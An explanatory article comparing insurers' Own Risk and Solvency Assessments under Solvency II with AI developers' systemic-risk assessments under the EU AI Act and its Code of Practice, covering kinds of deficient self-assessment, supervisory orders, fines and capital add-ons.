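# What happens when a risk self-assessment is deficient: Solvency II and the EU AI Act compared

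## What must insurers and AI developers report about their own risks?

European Union law requires both insurers and developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess the risks of their own business and report the result to a public authority. Insurers have had this duty since 2016 under Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurance companies (Directive 2009/138/EC). AI developers have had a comparable duty since August 2025 under the AI Act. In both cases, the authority relies heavily on the firm's own account, because the firm knows its policies or its model far better than an outsider can. But a firm that reports a large risk may have to hold extra capital or delay a product, so it has some reason to understate the risk.

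### The insurer's capital and its own assessment

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, so its supervisor needs to know whether it will have the money. National supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany and the ACPR in France, oversee insurers, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates them. The main measure of an insurer's ability to pay is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Article 101 of the directive, as reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets it at the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's basic own funds, with 99.5% confidence over one year. Own funds are the insurer's capital, roughly its assets minus its liabilities. If L is the fall in own funds over the coming year, the SCR is the amount x for which the probability that L is at most x is 99.5%. An insurer holding exactly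 that much should survive all but the worst year in 200.

An insurer's solvency ratio is its own funds divided by its SCR. For example, an insurer with €150 million of own funds and an SCR of €100 million has a ratio of 150%. An insurer is in breach if its ratio falls below 100%. Under Article 102, in EIOPA's *Frequency of calculation*, insurers must calculate the SCR at least once a year, hold enough eligible own funds to cover the last reported SCR, and monitor both amounts continuously.

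Most of the argument about self-assessment starts from the fact that the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) can be wrong for a particular company. Insurers calculate it with either a standard formula or their own internal model. The formula rests on general assumptions that may not fit an insurer with an unusual portfolio. The SCR also excludes some risks. It covers underwriting, market, credit and operational risk, but under Article 101 it leaves out reputational risk and risks from strategic decisions.

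Hence the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA. Under Article 45, whose text is in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, every insurer must assess three things:

1. its overall solvency needs, given its particular risks, its tolerance for risk and its business strategy;
2. whether it complies continuously with the capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions, the sums it sets aside for future claims;
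3. how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind its SCR.

The third item requires the insurer to look for places where the regulatory capital requirement understates its risks. EIOPA (2013) states in its explanatory text on the ORSA that an insurer cannot simply rely on the regulatory requirement being adequate for its business. The assessment must cover short-term and long-term risks, and the insurer must be able to demonstrate its methods and must use the results in its strategic decisions. It must also repeat the assessment without delay after any significant change in its risks.

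The ORSA is part of what Solvency II calls the system of governance: the board, the written policies, and the functions for risk management, actuarial work, compliance and internal audit. In its guidelines, EIOPA expects the board to do more than sign the finished document. It expects the board to take an active part in the ORSA by steering how staff carry it out and challenging what they find.

The insurer then reports the results to the national supervisor. According to EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, Article 306 of a more detailed EU regulation sets out what the insurer's report must contain. It must present the results and the insurer's conclusions, the methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the insurer's own estimate of its needs with its regulatory requirements and its own funds. The insurer must also quantify any significant deviations it has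 found.

Suppose an insurer with an SCR of €100 million concludes in its ORSA that it needs €120 million. Its requirement stays at €100 million, because Article 45(7) provides that the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". Only a separate decision can change the SCR, chiefly a capital add-on, which is an extra amount that the supervisor sets for one insurer. A frank ORSA can still lead to an add-on, because an insurer that reports a large departure from the SCR's assumptions gives its supervisor evidence for one.

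From 30 January 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) will require insurers to include in the ORSA an analysis of the wider economy and of their ability to pay obligations as they fall due, even under stress. Those with material exposure to climate risk will also have to analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below two degrees and one with warming well above two degrees. The assessment will become explicitly annual, though small and non-complex insurers and some captives (insurers that cover only their own corporate group) may do it every two years. In *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, Hadjistyllis (2026) reports that EIOPA proposed deleting about 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA, because the revised rules or settled practice had made them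 redundant.

### The AI developer's assessment

The AI Act imposes the corresponding duties on providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market, when the model carries "systemic risk". Article 55 concerns risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the definitions included in the Future of Life Institute's annotated online copy, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber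 offence and harmful manipulation.

The article sets four duties. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which range from requests for information to fines, followed a year later, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

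Only the duty on incidents mentions a report to the authority. Article 55 itself does not oblige a provider to write up its risk assessment and submit it before release. The provision for such a document comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, or sometimes one for several closely related models.

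The rules for a model report are much more prescriptive than those for an ORSA. The provider describes the model, its training and its expected use. It explains in detail why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It supplies all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view. It describes its safeguards and their limitations. It attaches any available reports from the external evaluators involved or, if it used none, explains why the Code allowed that.

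The Code requires a provider to update its report if any of the conditions it listed as invalidating its reasoning arises.

A provider must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 business days longer, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report containing the justification. After release, signatories must update the report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Serious incidents, new tools for the model and better testing methods can provide such grounds. A provider must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

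The Code has no equivalent of the SCR. Signatories define their own "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of capability at which a danger becomes more serious, and justify their own criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin, but the Code does not specify its size. An insurer's supervisor can compare the ORSA with a capital figure based on common rules, whereas the AI Office has the harder task of judging both the provider's risk assessment and the criteria behind it.

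Bad findings also have different consequences for AI developers and insurers. A signatory that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable has committed not to proceed until it has made them acceptable, and it may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The insurer in the earlier example could report a need of €120 million and continue selling policies without interruption.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The number of signatories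 is a poor guide to how many firms must write model reports. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They also warned that the Act's threshold, which presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, could soon capture hundreds of models.

A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It can follow a European harmonised standard, once one exists, or show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the European Commission to assess. For signatories, the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. Some failures are therefore easier to establish against a signatory than against a non-signatory. If OpenAI sent a model report two months late without agreement, the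 missed deadline would be enough to show a breach of the Code. Meta has accepted no such deadline, so the Commission would have to base its case on the Act itself.

### Five kinds of deficiency

A self-assessment can go wrong in at least five ways, and an authority needs different evidence for each. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

A *missing or late* assessment is the easiest to spot. For example, an insurer might buy a rival's portfolio of coastal property policies in March but not carry out its next ORSA until December, although Article 45 requires a new one without delay after a significant change in risk. An AI provider that has signed the Code might release a model in May but not send its first model report until July, with no interim report.

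An *incomplete* assessment is submitted on time but leaves something out. An insurer might cover its solvency needs and its compliance with the capital rules but skip the comparison of its risk profile with the assumptions behind its SCR. An AI provider might report at length on biological and cyber risks but omit loss of control. An official with a checklist can catch both omissions, though a checklist is much less help with a risk that nobody thought to include on it.

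A self-assessment with *poor methods* includes every heading, but the firm reached its numbers in an unsound way. For example, an insurer that has sold flood cover for ten years might treat the worst of those years as its worst case. If a one-in-200-year flood has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, independently of earlier years, the chance that ten years of records contain even one is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%, so the insurer has almost certainly never seen the event it most needs to plan for.

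The AI counterpart is under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do. If a model solves a dangerous task on 20% of independent attempts, a provider that allows only one attempt will usually record a failure. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and a determined misuser will try more than once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the Code's requirement that signatories match the capabilities of potential misusers, for example by giving the model more computing time or tools, or by fine-tuning it (training it further for the task).

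An *over-optimistic* assessment can use sound methods but make every judgement call in the same favourable direction. For example, an insurer might project a solvency ratio of 140% in three years' time, assuming that reinsurers will charge today's prices after a major storm and that few customers will cancel. Less favourable assumptions would give 105%. This kind of assessment is hard to challenge because each assumption is defensible on its own. Similarly, an AI model might score just under the provider's own danger tier, and the provider might declare the risk acceptable because it trusts its filters to stop nearly all misuse. Under the Code, the provider's safety margin should already allow for users getting around filters and for capabilities improving after the test, so the provider and the AI Office would argue about how wide the margin should be.

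An assessment is *knowingly false* when people at the firm know it is wrong. For example, an insurer's actuaries tell the board that its reserves for claims are €40 million short, but the insurer records a shortfall of €5 million in its ORSA. Similarly, an AI provider's testers get the model to give them working help with a dangerous pathogen, but the provider states in its model report that no tester managed it.

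An over-optimistic report and a knowingly false one can contain exactly the same words. To tell them apart, an authority must prove what the firm knew, which requires internal memos, raw test logs or a member of staff willing to talk. Poor methods can also be hard to distinguish from bad faith. For example, a firm may run a weaker test because it suspects what a stronger one would show, without writing anything false in its report.

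### Searching and disclosing

Candor about risk involves two acts, searching and disclosing. A firm searches when it runs an expensive test, commissions a review of old claims, or asks the colleague who has doubts. It discloses when it tells the authority what it found. A firm can do one well and the other badly, and a penalty can improve one while making the other worse.

If concealing a known danger brings a heavy fine but failing to look for one brings none, an AI provider that already has a bad test result has a strong reason to report it. A provider that has not yet run the test has a reason to avoid running it, since it cannot conceal what it never found. If only weak testing is penalised, providers will test harder, but one that finds something alarming and expects it to delay a release still has every reason to play it down. Similarly, an insurer that reopens its old claims files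 may understand its own business better, but it may also produce the document that its supervisor later cites for a capital add-on.

The split also makes results harder to interpret. If an authority raises its fines and the next round of reports contains fewer problems, the firms may have become safer, or they may have stopped looking for problems or stopped reporting them. The authority cannot tell which from the reports alone.

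## How do supervisors make an insurer repair a weak ORSA?

A national supervisor can demand a better ORSA without changing the insurer's capital requirement. It can begin with comments and meetings, then move to inspections, binding orders, fines and, in extreme cases, limits on the insurer's business. Most of this happens in private. Supervisors rarely publish orders that explicitly criticise an ORSA, and the two clearest examples are Danish. The harsher measures on public record mostly involve insurers that failed in other ways.

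### What supervisors check

Article 36 of the Solvency II Directive, which EIOPA reproduces in *Supervisory review process*, requires supervisors to regularly review each insurer's governance, the risks it faces and its ability to assess those risks. The governance review includes the ORSA. Supervisors must also assess the insurer's methods for identifying events that could damage its finances. An insurer can therefore fail the review even if its estimate of its capital needs is about right.

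Each supervisor decides how often and how thoroughly to review an insurer, taking into account its size and complexity. A small company with simple products can expect a lighter review than a multinational group.

Article 36 lets supervisors require an insurer to remedy a weakness they find, even if the insurer has not breached its SCR. It does not list remedies or set a deadline. Article 34 adds general powers to demand information from the insurer, inspect its premises, and take administrative or financial measures against it and its board members. National law sets the maximum fine.

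Supervisors can issue orders even to insurers with plenty of capital. Thisted Forsikring, a regional insurer, had a solvency ratio of 260% when the Danish supervisor, Finanstilsynet, inspected it. According to *Redegørelse om inspektion i Thisted Forsikring A/S* (2024), Finanstilsynet still ordered the company to set up an effective internal audit function and to improve its actuaries' report to management.

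### What is wrong with real ORSAs

EIOPA published its first review of ORSA practice on 19 June 2017. It covered the position at the end of 2016, the first year of Solvency II (Zweimueller, 2018). According to the law firm William Fry's *EIOPA Publishes Supervisory Assessment of the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, EIOPA found that most insurers had made good progress. But it thought insurers relied too much on the standard formula, and it wanted them to involve their boards more and consider a wider range of risks.

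That last criticism concerns the core of the ORSA. Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, found the same problem two years later and quantified it. *Försäkringsföretagens egna risk- och solvensbedömningar* (Finansinspektionen, 2019) describes a survey of 31 insurers, visits to three of them, and the supervisor's reading of the ORSA reports that insurers had filed.

All 31 insurers answered that they had based their overall solvency needs on their own risks, risk tolerance and strategy. But Finansinspektionen found that most of the assessments in the filed reports started from the SCR calculation, and that insurers often had not quantified their overall needs at all. Seven of the 31 put their needs at exactly the standard formula amount. Such a match can be legitimate, but Finansinspektionen expects an analysis of the insurer's own risks to support it.

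Many other reports gave the need as a round percentage of the SCR, such as 120%, usually without showing the calculation. Finansinspektionen interpreted these percentages as showing how much risk the insurer was willing to take. The insurer in the earlier example, which reported a need of €120 million against an SCR of €100 million, might have measured an extra €20 million of risk, or might just as well have added a cushion without measuring anything.

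Insurers' comparisons of their own risks with the SCR's assumptions were often weak too. Of the 31 insurers, 27 had used EIOPA's document explaining the assumptions behind the standard formula, but only nine had defined what would count as a significant difference from them. EIOPA's guidelines allow an insurer to begin with a qualitative comparison and stop there if it finds no significant difference, so an insurer that hasn't defined "significant" can always stop there. Finansinspektionen also noticed that insurers tended to explain why the formula suited them when they should have described where it did not.

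The insurers did better at identifying risks that the formula doesn't list. Twenty had identified some, such as liquidity risk or the risk that their own models were wrong, although most discussed these without giving a capital figure. Eighteen used at least some methods or assumptions of their own.

Finansinspektionen suspected that many boards were not involved enough in the ORSA. Every insurer surveyed had a written, board-approved ORSA policy, but the reports and board minutes often showed little of what the directors had contributed. Eleven insurers had outsourced some or all of the work. The rules allow this, though the insurer remains responsible for the result.

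These findings come from one country in 2019, and Finansinspektionen did not publish a failure rate for all Swedish insurers. Still, they suggest that an insurer can describe its ORSA process much more favourably than the resulting document justifies. The most common defects were missing analysis and poor methods.

Similar problems have arisen with newer risks such as climate change. In April 2021, EIOPA told insurers and supervisors how it expected them to handle climate scenarios in the ORSA. More than four years later, EIOPA (2025) still saw important challenges in making the use of these scenarios effective, consistent and comparable across Europe.

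### Comments, meetings and inspections

The gentlest response is to tell the whole industry what a good ORSA should contain, which a supervisor can do without accusing any one company of having a deficient assessment. Finansinspektionen had commented on individual reports since Solvency II began, but it kept finding weaknesses, so it ran a survey and published its expectations. Ireland's central bank took a similar approach to "social inflation" in the United States, meaning rising claims costs caused by litigation and larger jury awards. After surveying specialty insurers and reinsurers, it told them to consider what this meant for their groups and reflect it in their ORSAs, as William Fry reported.

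A supervisor can write back to an individual insurer and ask for more work on its ORSA. If a property insurer submits an ORSA with no flood scenario, for example, the supervisor might ask it to model a severe flood, reassess its overall solvency needs and have the board approve the new version. If that version is no better, a sensible next step is to meet the directors, who can explain who chose the scenarios, whether anyone objected, and what the company would do if such a flood happened.

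Supervisors can draw on Finansinspektionen's expectations in such a meeting. The authority wants directors to decide how to design the stress tests and to examine the risk analysis behind them, and it wants insurers to assess a planned change in the business before the board decides on it. A director who approved an expansion along the coast before seeing the flood analysis would have to explain why.

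Supervisors can find some defects only by inspecting the company on site. The French supervisor, ACPR, has begun on-site checks of whether insurers correctly identify sustainability risks, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). A report from head office can list climate or cyber risk even though the staff who handle it use different definitions or have never heard of the ORSA. Inspectors can compare the report with the company's working papers, if those papers exist.

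### Orders that name the ORSA

The next step is unusually easy to see in Denmark, because several insurers have posted their supervisor's inspection statements on their websites. In June 2025, Finanstilsynet, the Danish supervisor, inspected DSV Insurance, which belongs to the logistics company DSV and insures both the group and its customers. *Redegørelse om inspektion i DSV Insurance A/S* reports that the board's ORSA for 2024 did not assess all material risks. The gaps included IT security, compliance and climate risk. The ORSA also failed to state the company's overall solvency needs, which is one of the three things Article 45 requires.

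Finanstilsynet ordered DSV Insurance to include every material risk in its ORSA. The regulator's statement gives no deadline. It also contains orders on the board's policies, the actuarial function and the internal audit plan, so the ORSA was one of several weaknesses.

DSV Insurance (2026) replied publicly on 20 January 2026 that it had strengthened its processes and complied with the orders before it received the inspection report. It added that many of the orders concerned updated and formal documentation, and that these matters had made no material difference to the quality of its insurance operations. This is somewhat at odds with Finanstilsynet's description of the ORSA as central to the board's understanding of how bad events could hurt the company. If the directors had never assessed IT security in the ORSA, adding it should have required some new thinking as well as new paperwork.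 An outsider cannot tell whether the company did both without seeing the new ORSA.

The other published order concerns Privatsikring, which sells insurance through banks and belongs to the Alm. Brand group. When Finanstilsynet inspected its IT risk management in February 2024, the company depended heavily on IT and was still being integrated into the group, both of which raised its operational risk. The standard formula includes a charge for operational risk, but its assumptions are based on a hypothetical average European insurer. The board had not considered whether Privatsikring's current risk was higher than the formula assumed.

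*Redegørelse om funktionsinspektion i Forsikringsselskabet Privatsikring A/S* reports that Finanstilsynet ordered the company to properly consider that difference in its ORSA, so that it could judge whether the SCR reflected its actual operational risk. The statement gives neither a deadline nor an outcome. The inspectors also found that the IT governance department used different categories of probability and impact from the company's main risk function. A risk that one team rated as severe might therefore have looked moderate to the other, and probably no one would have noticed this from the ORSA alone.

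The Privatsikring order required the company to make the comparison but allowed it to conclude that the formula was adequate. Swedish insurers worry that if they find differences, they will have to hold more capital. Finansinspektionen has tried to calm this worry by stating that it will not automatically take further action when an insurer identifies differences. That wording leaves it considerable discretion, so an insurer close to its capital limit may not find it very reassuring.

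Remediation orders are routine in Denmark. Finanstilsynet issued 501 in 2025 and 721 in 2024, according to its *Tilsynsindsatser 2025*, apparently across all the financial companies it supervises. Few of the published insurance orders mention the ORSA. Thisted Forsikring's did not, and neither did those in Finanstilsynet's *Redegørelse om inspektion i LB Forsikring A/S* (2025), which covered audit planning, outsourcing and the treatment of deferred taxes. The two companies may have had good ORSAs, or the inspectors may have spent their time on other matters.

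Supervisors can take a long time to issue orders. Finanstilsynet aims to finish an inspection within eight months, and did so for 137 of the 155 it completed in 2025. It published its statement on LB Forsikring 28 months after the inspection, for reasons unrelated to the company, and acknowledged that conditions there might have changed since. Insurers normally carry out an ORSA every year, so even an eight-month inspection may end after the company has finished its next ORSA.

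### When an order is not enough

If an insurer does not repair its governance, the supervisor may be able to impose a capital add-on, but only after giving its orders time to work. In *Kendelse af 3. februar 2022*, the Danish appeals board Erhvervsankenævnet (2022) annulled an add-on of DKK 39.2 million that the supervisor, Finanstilsynet, had imposed only five days after issuing governance orders. The board saw no basis, at that point, for assuming that the orders were ineffective.

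A fine punishes the failure, and a supervisor can impose one even after the insurer has corrected it. Ireland's first enforcement action under Solvency II is an example, although it concerned the SCR and the central bank did not cite the ORSA. Two companies in the PartnerRe group had taken too much credit for reinsurance when calculating their capital requirements. One of them, PartnerRe Ireland Insurance, overstated its solvency ratio by an average of 93 percentage points in each quarter of 2016. On the corrected figures, it breached its SCR from the second quarter to the end of the year.

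Outside actuaries warned both companies in October 2014 that the central bank might reject their method, and advised them to ask it. Auditors raised the issue again from August 2016. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2018), the companies did not ask, and their boards did not receive this critical information. The boards could therefore hardly have included the doubt in an ORSA.

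PartnerRe Ireland Insurance alerted the central bank to a possible breach on 20 March 2017, as the law required, and the other company reported its error in April. In June, the central bank gave both companies a Risk Mitigation Programme, its plan for correcting the weaknesses. The companies hired a consultant, resubmitted their figures and repaired their controls. The central bank still opened an investigation in September 2017, and in August 2018 it fined them a combined €1.54 million. It took account of their cooperation, early settlement and repairs, but its explanation of the fines does not list their reporting of the error as a separate factor.

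AXA Life Europe paid a larger fine for a longer failure. Its German branch had issued about 25,500 policies whose documents mentioned a guarantee from the parent company without making clear that it was conditional. BaFin raised the problem in 2006, but for 13 years the insurer had no effective process for identifying and managing the resulting risks. The Central Bank of Ireland (2022, *Enforcement Action*) set the fine at €5.2 million and reduced it to €3.64 million for early settlement. The legal maximum was €10 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever was greater. This case was not about the ORSA either, but an ORSA should expose this kind of failure to identify and manage a known risk.

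Supervisors can also pursue managers. The Central Bank of Ireland fined RSA Insurance Ireland €3.5 million in 2018 for failing to keep enough money in reserve for claims. It later fined Rory O'Connor, the company's finance chief from 2010 to 2013, €70,000 and disqualified him for eight years and four months, as it announced in *Enforcement Action*. In December 2025 it disqualified another executive, Philip Smith. In *Public statement relating to Enforcement Action*, the bank judged that his conduct also merited a fine of €120,000, but noted that it could not impose a fine likely to bankrupt him. Disqualification can end a career even when there is little money to collect. But Smith's came about 12 years after O'Connor had left his post, which is a long delay for a penalty meant to deter.

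Limits on an insurer's business are harsher still. Elite Insurance, a Gibraltar insurer, had sold a little over 140,000 construction policies in France, according to the French supervisor, the ACPR (2019). After Elite failed for several months in 2018 to ensure that claims were handled, the ACPR barred it from selling in France for two years. The decision was criticised in the French insurance law journal bjda.fr (2020) for ignoring that claims handling had resumed before the disciplinary case began. Elite had stopped writing new policies in 2017 on its home supervisor's orders, so the ban is unlikely to have reduced its sales much at first.

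The home supervisor's most severe power, under Article 144 of the directive, is to withdraw the authorisation of an insurer that seriously fails in its legal obligations. A weak ORSA alone seems very unlikely to justify this, but repeatedly ignoring orders to repair it might, particularly if the supervisor could no longer tell whether the insurer could pay its claims.

### What confidentiality hides

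Insurers do not have to publish the ORSA reports they send to supervisors. Article 64 of the directive also binds officials to professional secrecy, so they can generally disclose confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual companies. EIOPA and Finansinspektionen could therefore describe common weaknesses without naming the insurers.

Outsiders cannot count how many ORSAs supervisors send back, how many attempts an insurer needs, or how often it misses a deadline. Successful cases are especially hard to see, because if an insurer fixes its flood scenario after one telephone call, there is no order to publish. Published cases therefore overrepresent problems that lasted until an inspection, and countries such as Denmark where inspection results become public.

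French sanctions that name the ORSA are hard to find, if there are any. The ACPR may have resolved problems in private, so the scarcity of sanctions is a poor measure of the quality of French ORSAs. Dutch, Maltese and other supervisors may have public cases beyond the two Danish ones. Even so, an insurer deciding how much effort to put into its next ORSA has very few examples of what happens to a company that does it badly.

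## When does a weak ORSA raise an insurer's capital requirement?

A weak ORSA raises an insurer's capital requirement only if the supervisor decides to set a capital add-on, which Article 37 of the Solvency II Directive allows in limited cases. A poor ORSA can lead to an add-on in two ways. If the insurer has overlooked a risk that its SCR also misses, the supervisor can recalculate the SCR and add the difference as a risk-profile add-on. If the ORSA is so poor that the insurer cannot manage its risks properly, the supervisor can set a governance add-on for that failing alone. The supervisor has numerical thresholds to guide the risk-profile add-on but relies mostly on judgement for the governance add-on.

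### The cases in Article 37

Article 37, whose text is in EIOPA's *Capital add-on*, allows an add-on in four cases:

- **(a)** The insurer uses the standard formula, and its risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions. In addition, it must be inappropriate to make the insurer build an internal model, or the attempt must have failed, or the model must still be under development.
- **(b)** The insurer uses an internal model that does not adequately capture some quantifiable risks, and it has failed to adapt the model within an appropriate time.
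- **(c)** The insurer's system of governance falls significantly short of the standards, so that it cannot properly identify, measure, monitor, manage and report its risks. Other measures alone must also be unlikely to repair this in time.
- **(d)** The insurer uses certain adjustments or transitional measures that affect how it values its liabilities, and its risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind them.

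Cases (a) and (b) produce risk-profile add-ons, and case (c) produces governance add-ons. None of the four cases mentions the ORSA. In cases (a) and (b), the ORSA matters as evidence because it should contain the insurer's comparison of its risks with the SCR's assumptions. In case (c), a weak ORSA can itself be the governance failing, because Article 45 is in the part of the directive that sets the governance standards.

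The article also allows add-ons only "in exceptional circumstances". In Ireland, according to Better Regulation's *Regulation 39 Capital add-on*, these exist where one of the listed cases applies, so the central bank does not have to show that the insurer is unusual in some other way. The article's wording alone could be read as requiring that in addition to one of the four cases. The central bank "may" impose an add-on when a case applies, but it does not have to.

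### Recalculating the SCR

Suppose an insurer has an SCR of €200 million and own funds of €320 million, a solvency ratio of 160%. It uses the standard formula and sells a lot of flood cover in one river valley. The formula assumes that an insurer's policies are more widely spread, but this insurer copies the formula's figure for flood risk into its ORSA without checking whether that assumption fits.

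The supervisor now has to work out what the SCR would be if the formula reflected the insurer's actual risks. EIOPA's *Calculation of add-ons in relation to deviations from SCR assumptions* gives the rule, which is Article 282 of the more detailed EU regulation:

add-on = modified SCR − current SCR

Both amounts exclude any other add-on. If the modified SCR is €224 million, the add-on is €24 million, or 12% of the current SCR.

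Whether 12% is enough depends on Article 279 of the same regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014). If the modified SCR is at least 10% higher than the current one, the supervisor must conclude that the insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions, unless it has strong evidence to the contrary. At 15% or more, it must conclude this regardless of other evidence. The supervisor therefore has to calculate the add-on before it knows whether either threshold is met.

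For a gap between 10% and 15%, the contrary evidence must concern the factors in Article 276, which include the size and nature of the gap, the likely harm to policyholders, how sensitive the assumptions are, and how long the gap will last. Our insurer might show, for example, that half of its flood policies expire in two months and that it will not renew them. With a gap of 16%, the same argument could not stop the supervisor from finding the gap significant, though it might persuade the supervisor not to use its power.

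A supervisor could presumably still find a gap below 10% significant under the Article 276 factors, because Article 279 does not say that smaller gaps are insignificant. But it would have to make that case without a presumption in its favour.

The thresholds apply to the whole SCR, which means that an insurer can be badly wrong about one risk and stay under them. Insurers do not simply add up their risks, because the worst flood and the worst market crash are unlikely to arrive in the same year. Suppose, more simply than in the real formula, that flood risk is independent of everything else. Then:

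SCR = √(flood² + other risks²)

With €80 million for flood and about €183 million for everything else, the SCR is €200 million. If the true flood figure is €120 million, which is 50% higher, the SCR rises only 9.5%, to about €219 million. For the SCR to reach €224 million, the flood figure would have to be about €129 million.

Insurers add operational risk to the rest without this discount, but if it accounts for €10 million of a €200 million SCR, it would still have to triple before the gap reached 10%. The Danish order required Privatsikring to compare its operational risk with the formula's assumptions. Even if the company had found a large difference, the effect on its total SCR might have been too small to reach either threshold.

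### What goes into the recalculation

The modified SCR must meet the same standard as the ordinary one, 99.5% confidence over one year, so the supervisor cannot copy a higher figure from the ORSA. An insurer may have used a three-year horizon in its ORSA, or included capital for damage to its reputation, which the SCR excludes. It could therefore report a need of €240 million and still have a modified SCR of €224 million.

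Under Article 283, the supervisor should first change the assumptions and parameters that do not fit the insurer, and can include quantifiable risks that the formula leaves out. If that is insufficient or inappropriate, the supervisor uses another actuarial or statistical method. As a last resort, it can compare the insurer with others that have similar risks. The calculation should use the insurer's own data where they are accurate, complete and appropriate, and otherwise data that are directly relevant to its business. If an insurer never recorded the locations of the houses it insures, the supervisor may therefore rely on other companies' figures.

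Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2012* (2015), a supervisor can also require an insurer to calculate its own add-on according to the supervisor's specifications. This is a sensible way to get current figures, but the same staff may have written the weak ORSA, so the supervisor would need to check their work.

If the formula overstates an insurer's other risks, this does not automatically reduce the add-on. For example, our insurer's motor policies may be safer than the formula assumes, and correcting for this would lower the SCR by €10 million. The supervisor must ignore this reduction unless the insurer meets three conditions: there is a sound method for measuring it, neither insurer-specific parameters nor an internal model would be an appropriate way to deal with it, and the SCR after the offset still meets the 99.5% standard. If the insurer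 meets them, the modified SCR falls from €224 million to €214 million, and the gap falls from 12% to 7%, below the first threshold.

Even when the gap is significant, the supervisor must consider requiring an insurer on the standard formula to develop an internal model before it sets a capital add-on. Under Article 280, requiring a model is inappropriate if the cost and effort would be disproportionate to the size of the gap, which may well be the case for a small insurer with a €24 million gap. The requirement counts as ineffective if the insurer develops no model, or develops one that fails the conditions for approval. The supervisor can also set an add-on to cover the gap while the insurer builds its model.

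An insurer that already has an internal model gets a chance to fix it. The supervisor sets an appropriate period, taking into account the likely harm to policyholders, but Article 281 caps it at six months.

A good ORSA would not have prevented the €24 million add-on in this example. The concentration of flood cover creates the gap, and an insurer that described that concentration perfectly would have the same modified SCR. If the standard formula suits an insurer well, even a terrible ORSA provides no ground for a risk-profile add-on. A later section considers whether this arrangement gives an insurer a reason to be frank.

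### When the ORSA itself is the problem

To impose a governance add-on, the supervisor has to establish that the insurer falls significantly short of the governance standards, that this prevents it from handling its risks properly, and that other measures alone are unlikely to improve matters enough within an appropriate time. The supervisor does not have to find any gap in the SCR.

Most bad ORSAs would probably fail at least one of these tests. Article 277, reproduced in EIOPA's *Assessment of a significant deviation as regards the governance*, lists what a supervisor must consider when deciding whether a shortcoming is significant. The factors are the effect on the sound management of the business, whether the insurer ignored a requirement or merely carried it out badly, the likely harm to policyholders, the probable financial loss, and how long the problem will last. The supervisor must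 also take into account that companies of different sizes can organise themselves well in different ways.

An ORSA that arrives three weeks late or omits a required table is a breach, but the insurer may still understand its risks. The argument for a capital add-on is much stronger if the board has approved the same copied document for three years, nobody at the company can explain the figures, and the risk managers have no reliable record of what the company insures. By then, the weak ORSA is usually one of several problems.

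The time condition is often the hardest to judge. Article 281 again sets a maximum of six months for the period that the supervisor considers. The supervisor asks whether orders and other measures are *unlikely* to work within that period, so it does not always have to wait the full six months. But it needs some basis for its prediction and can lose on appeal without one. The Danish appeals board, for example, annulled an add-on set five days after the governance orders.

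An insurer can usually rewrite a thin ORSA in less than six months, so a remediation order should be enough. Replacing an unreliable policy database might take a year. Under the wording of Articles 37 and 281, an insurer with that problem could face a governance add-on even if it cooperates fully, because it could not fix the problem soon enough. The extra capital would serve as protection while the work continues.

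Under Article 37, the capital add-on must be proportionate to the material risks that arise from the deficiencies, but no formula determines its size. Under Article 286 of the European Commission's regulation, the supervisor should also consider the Article 277 factors and, where appropriate, add-ons it has set for comparable failings at insurers with similar risks.

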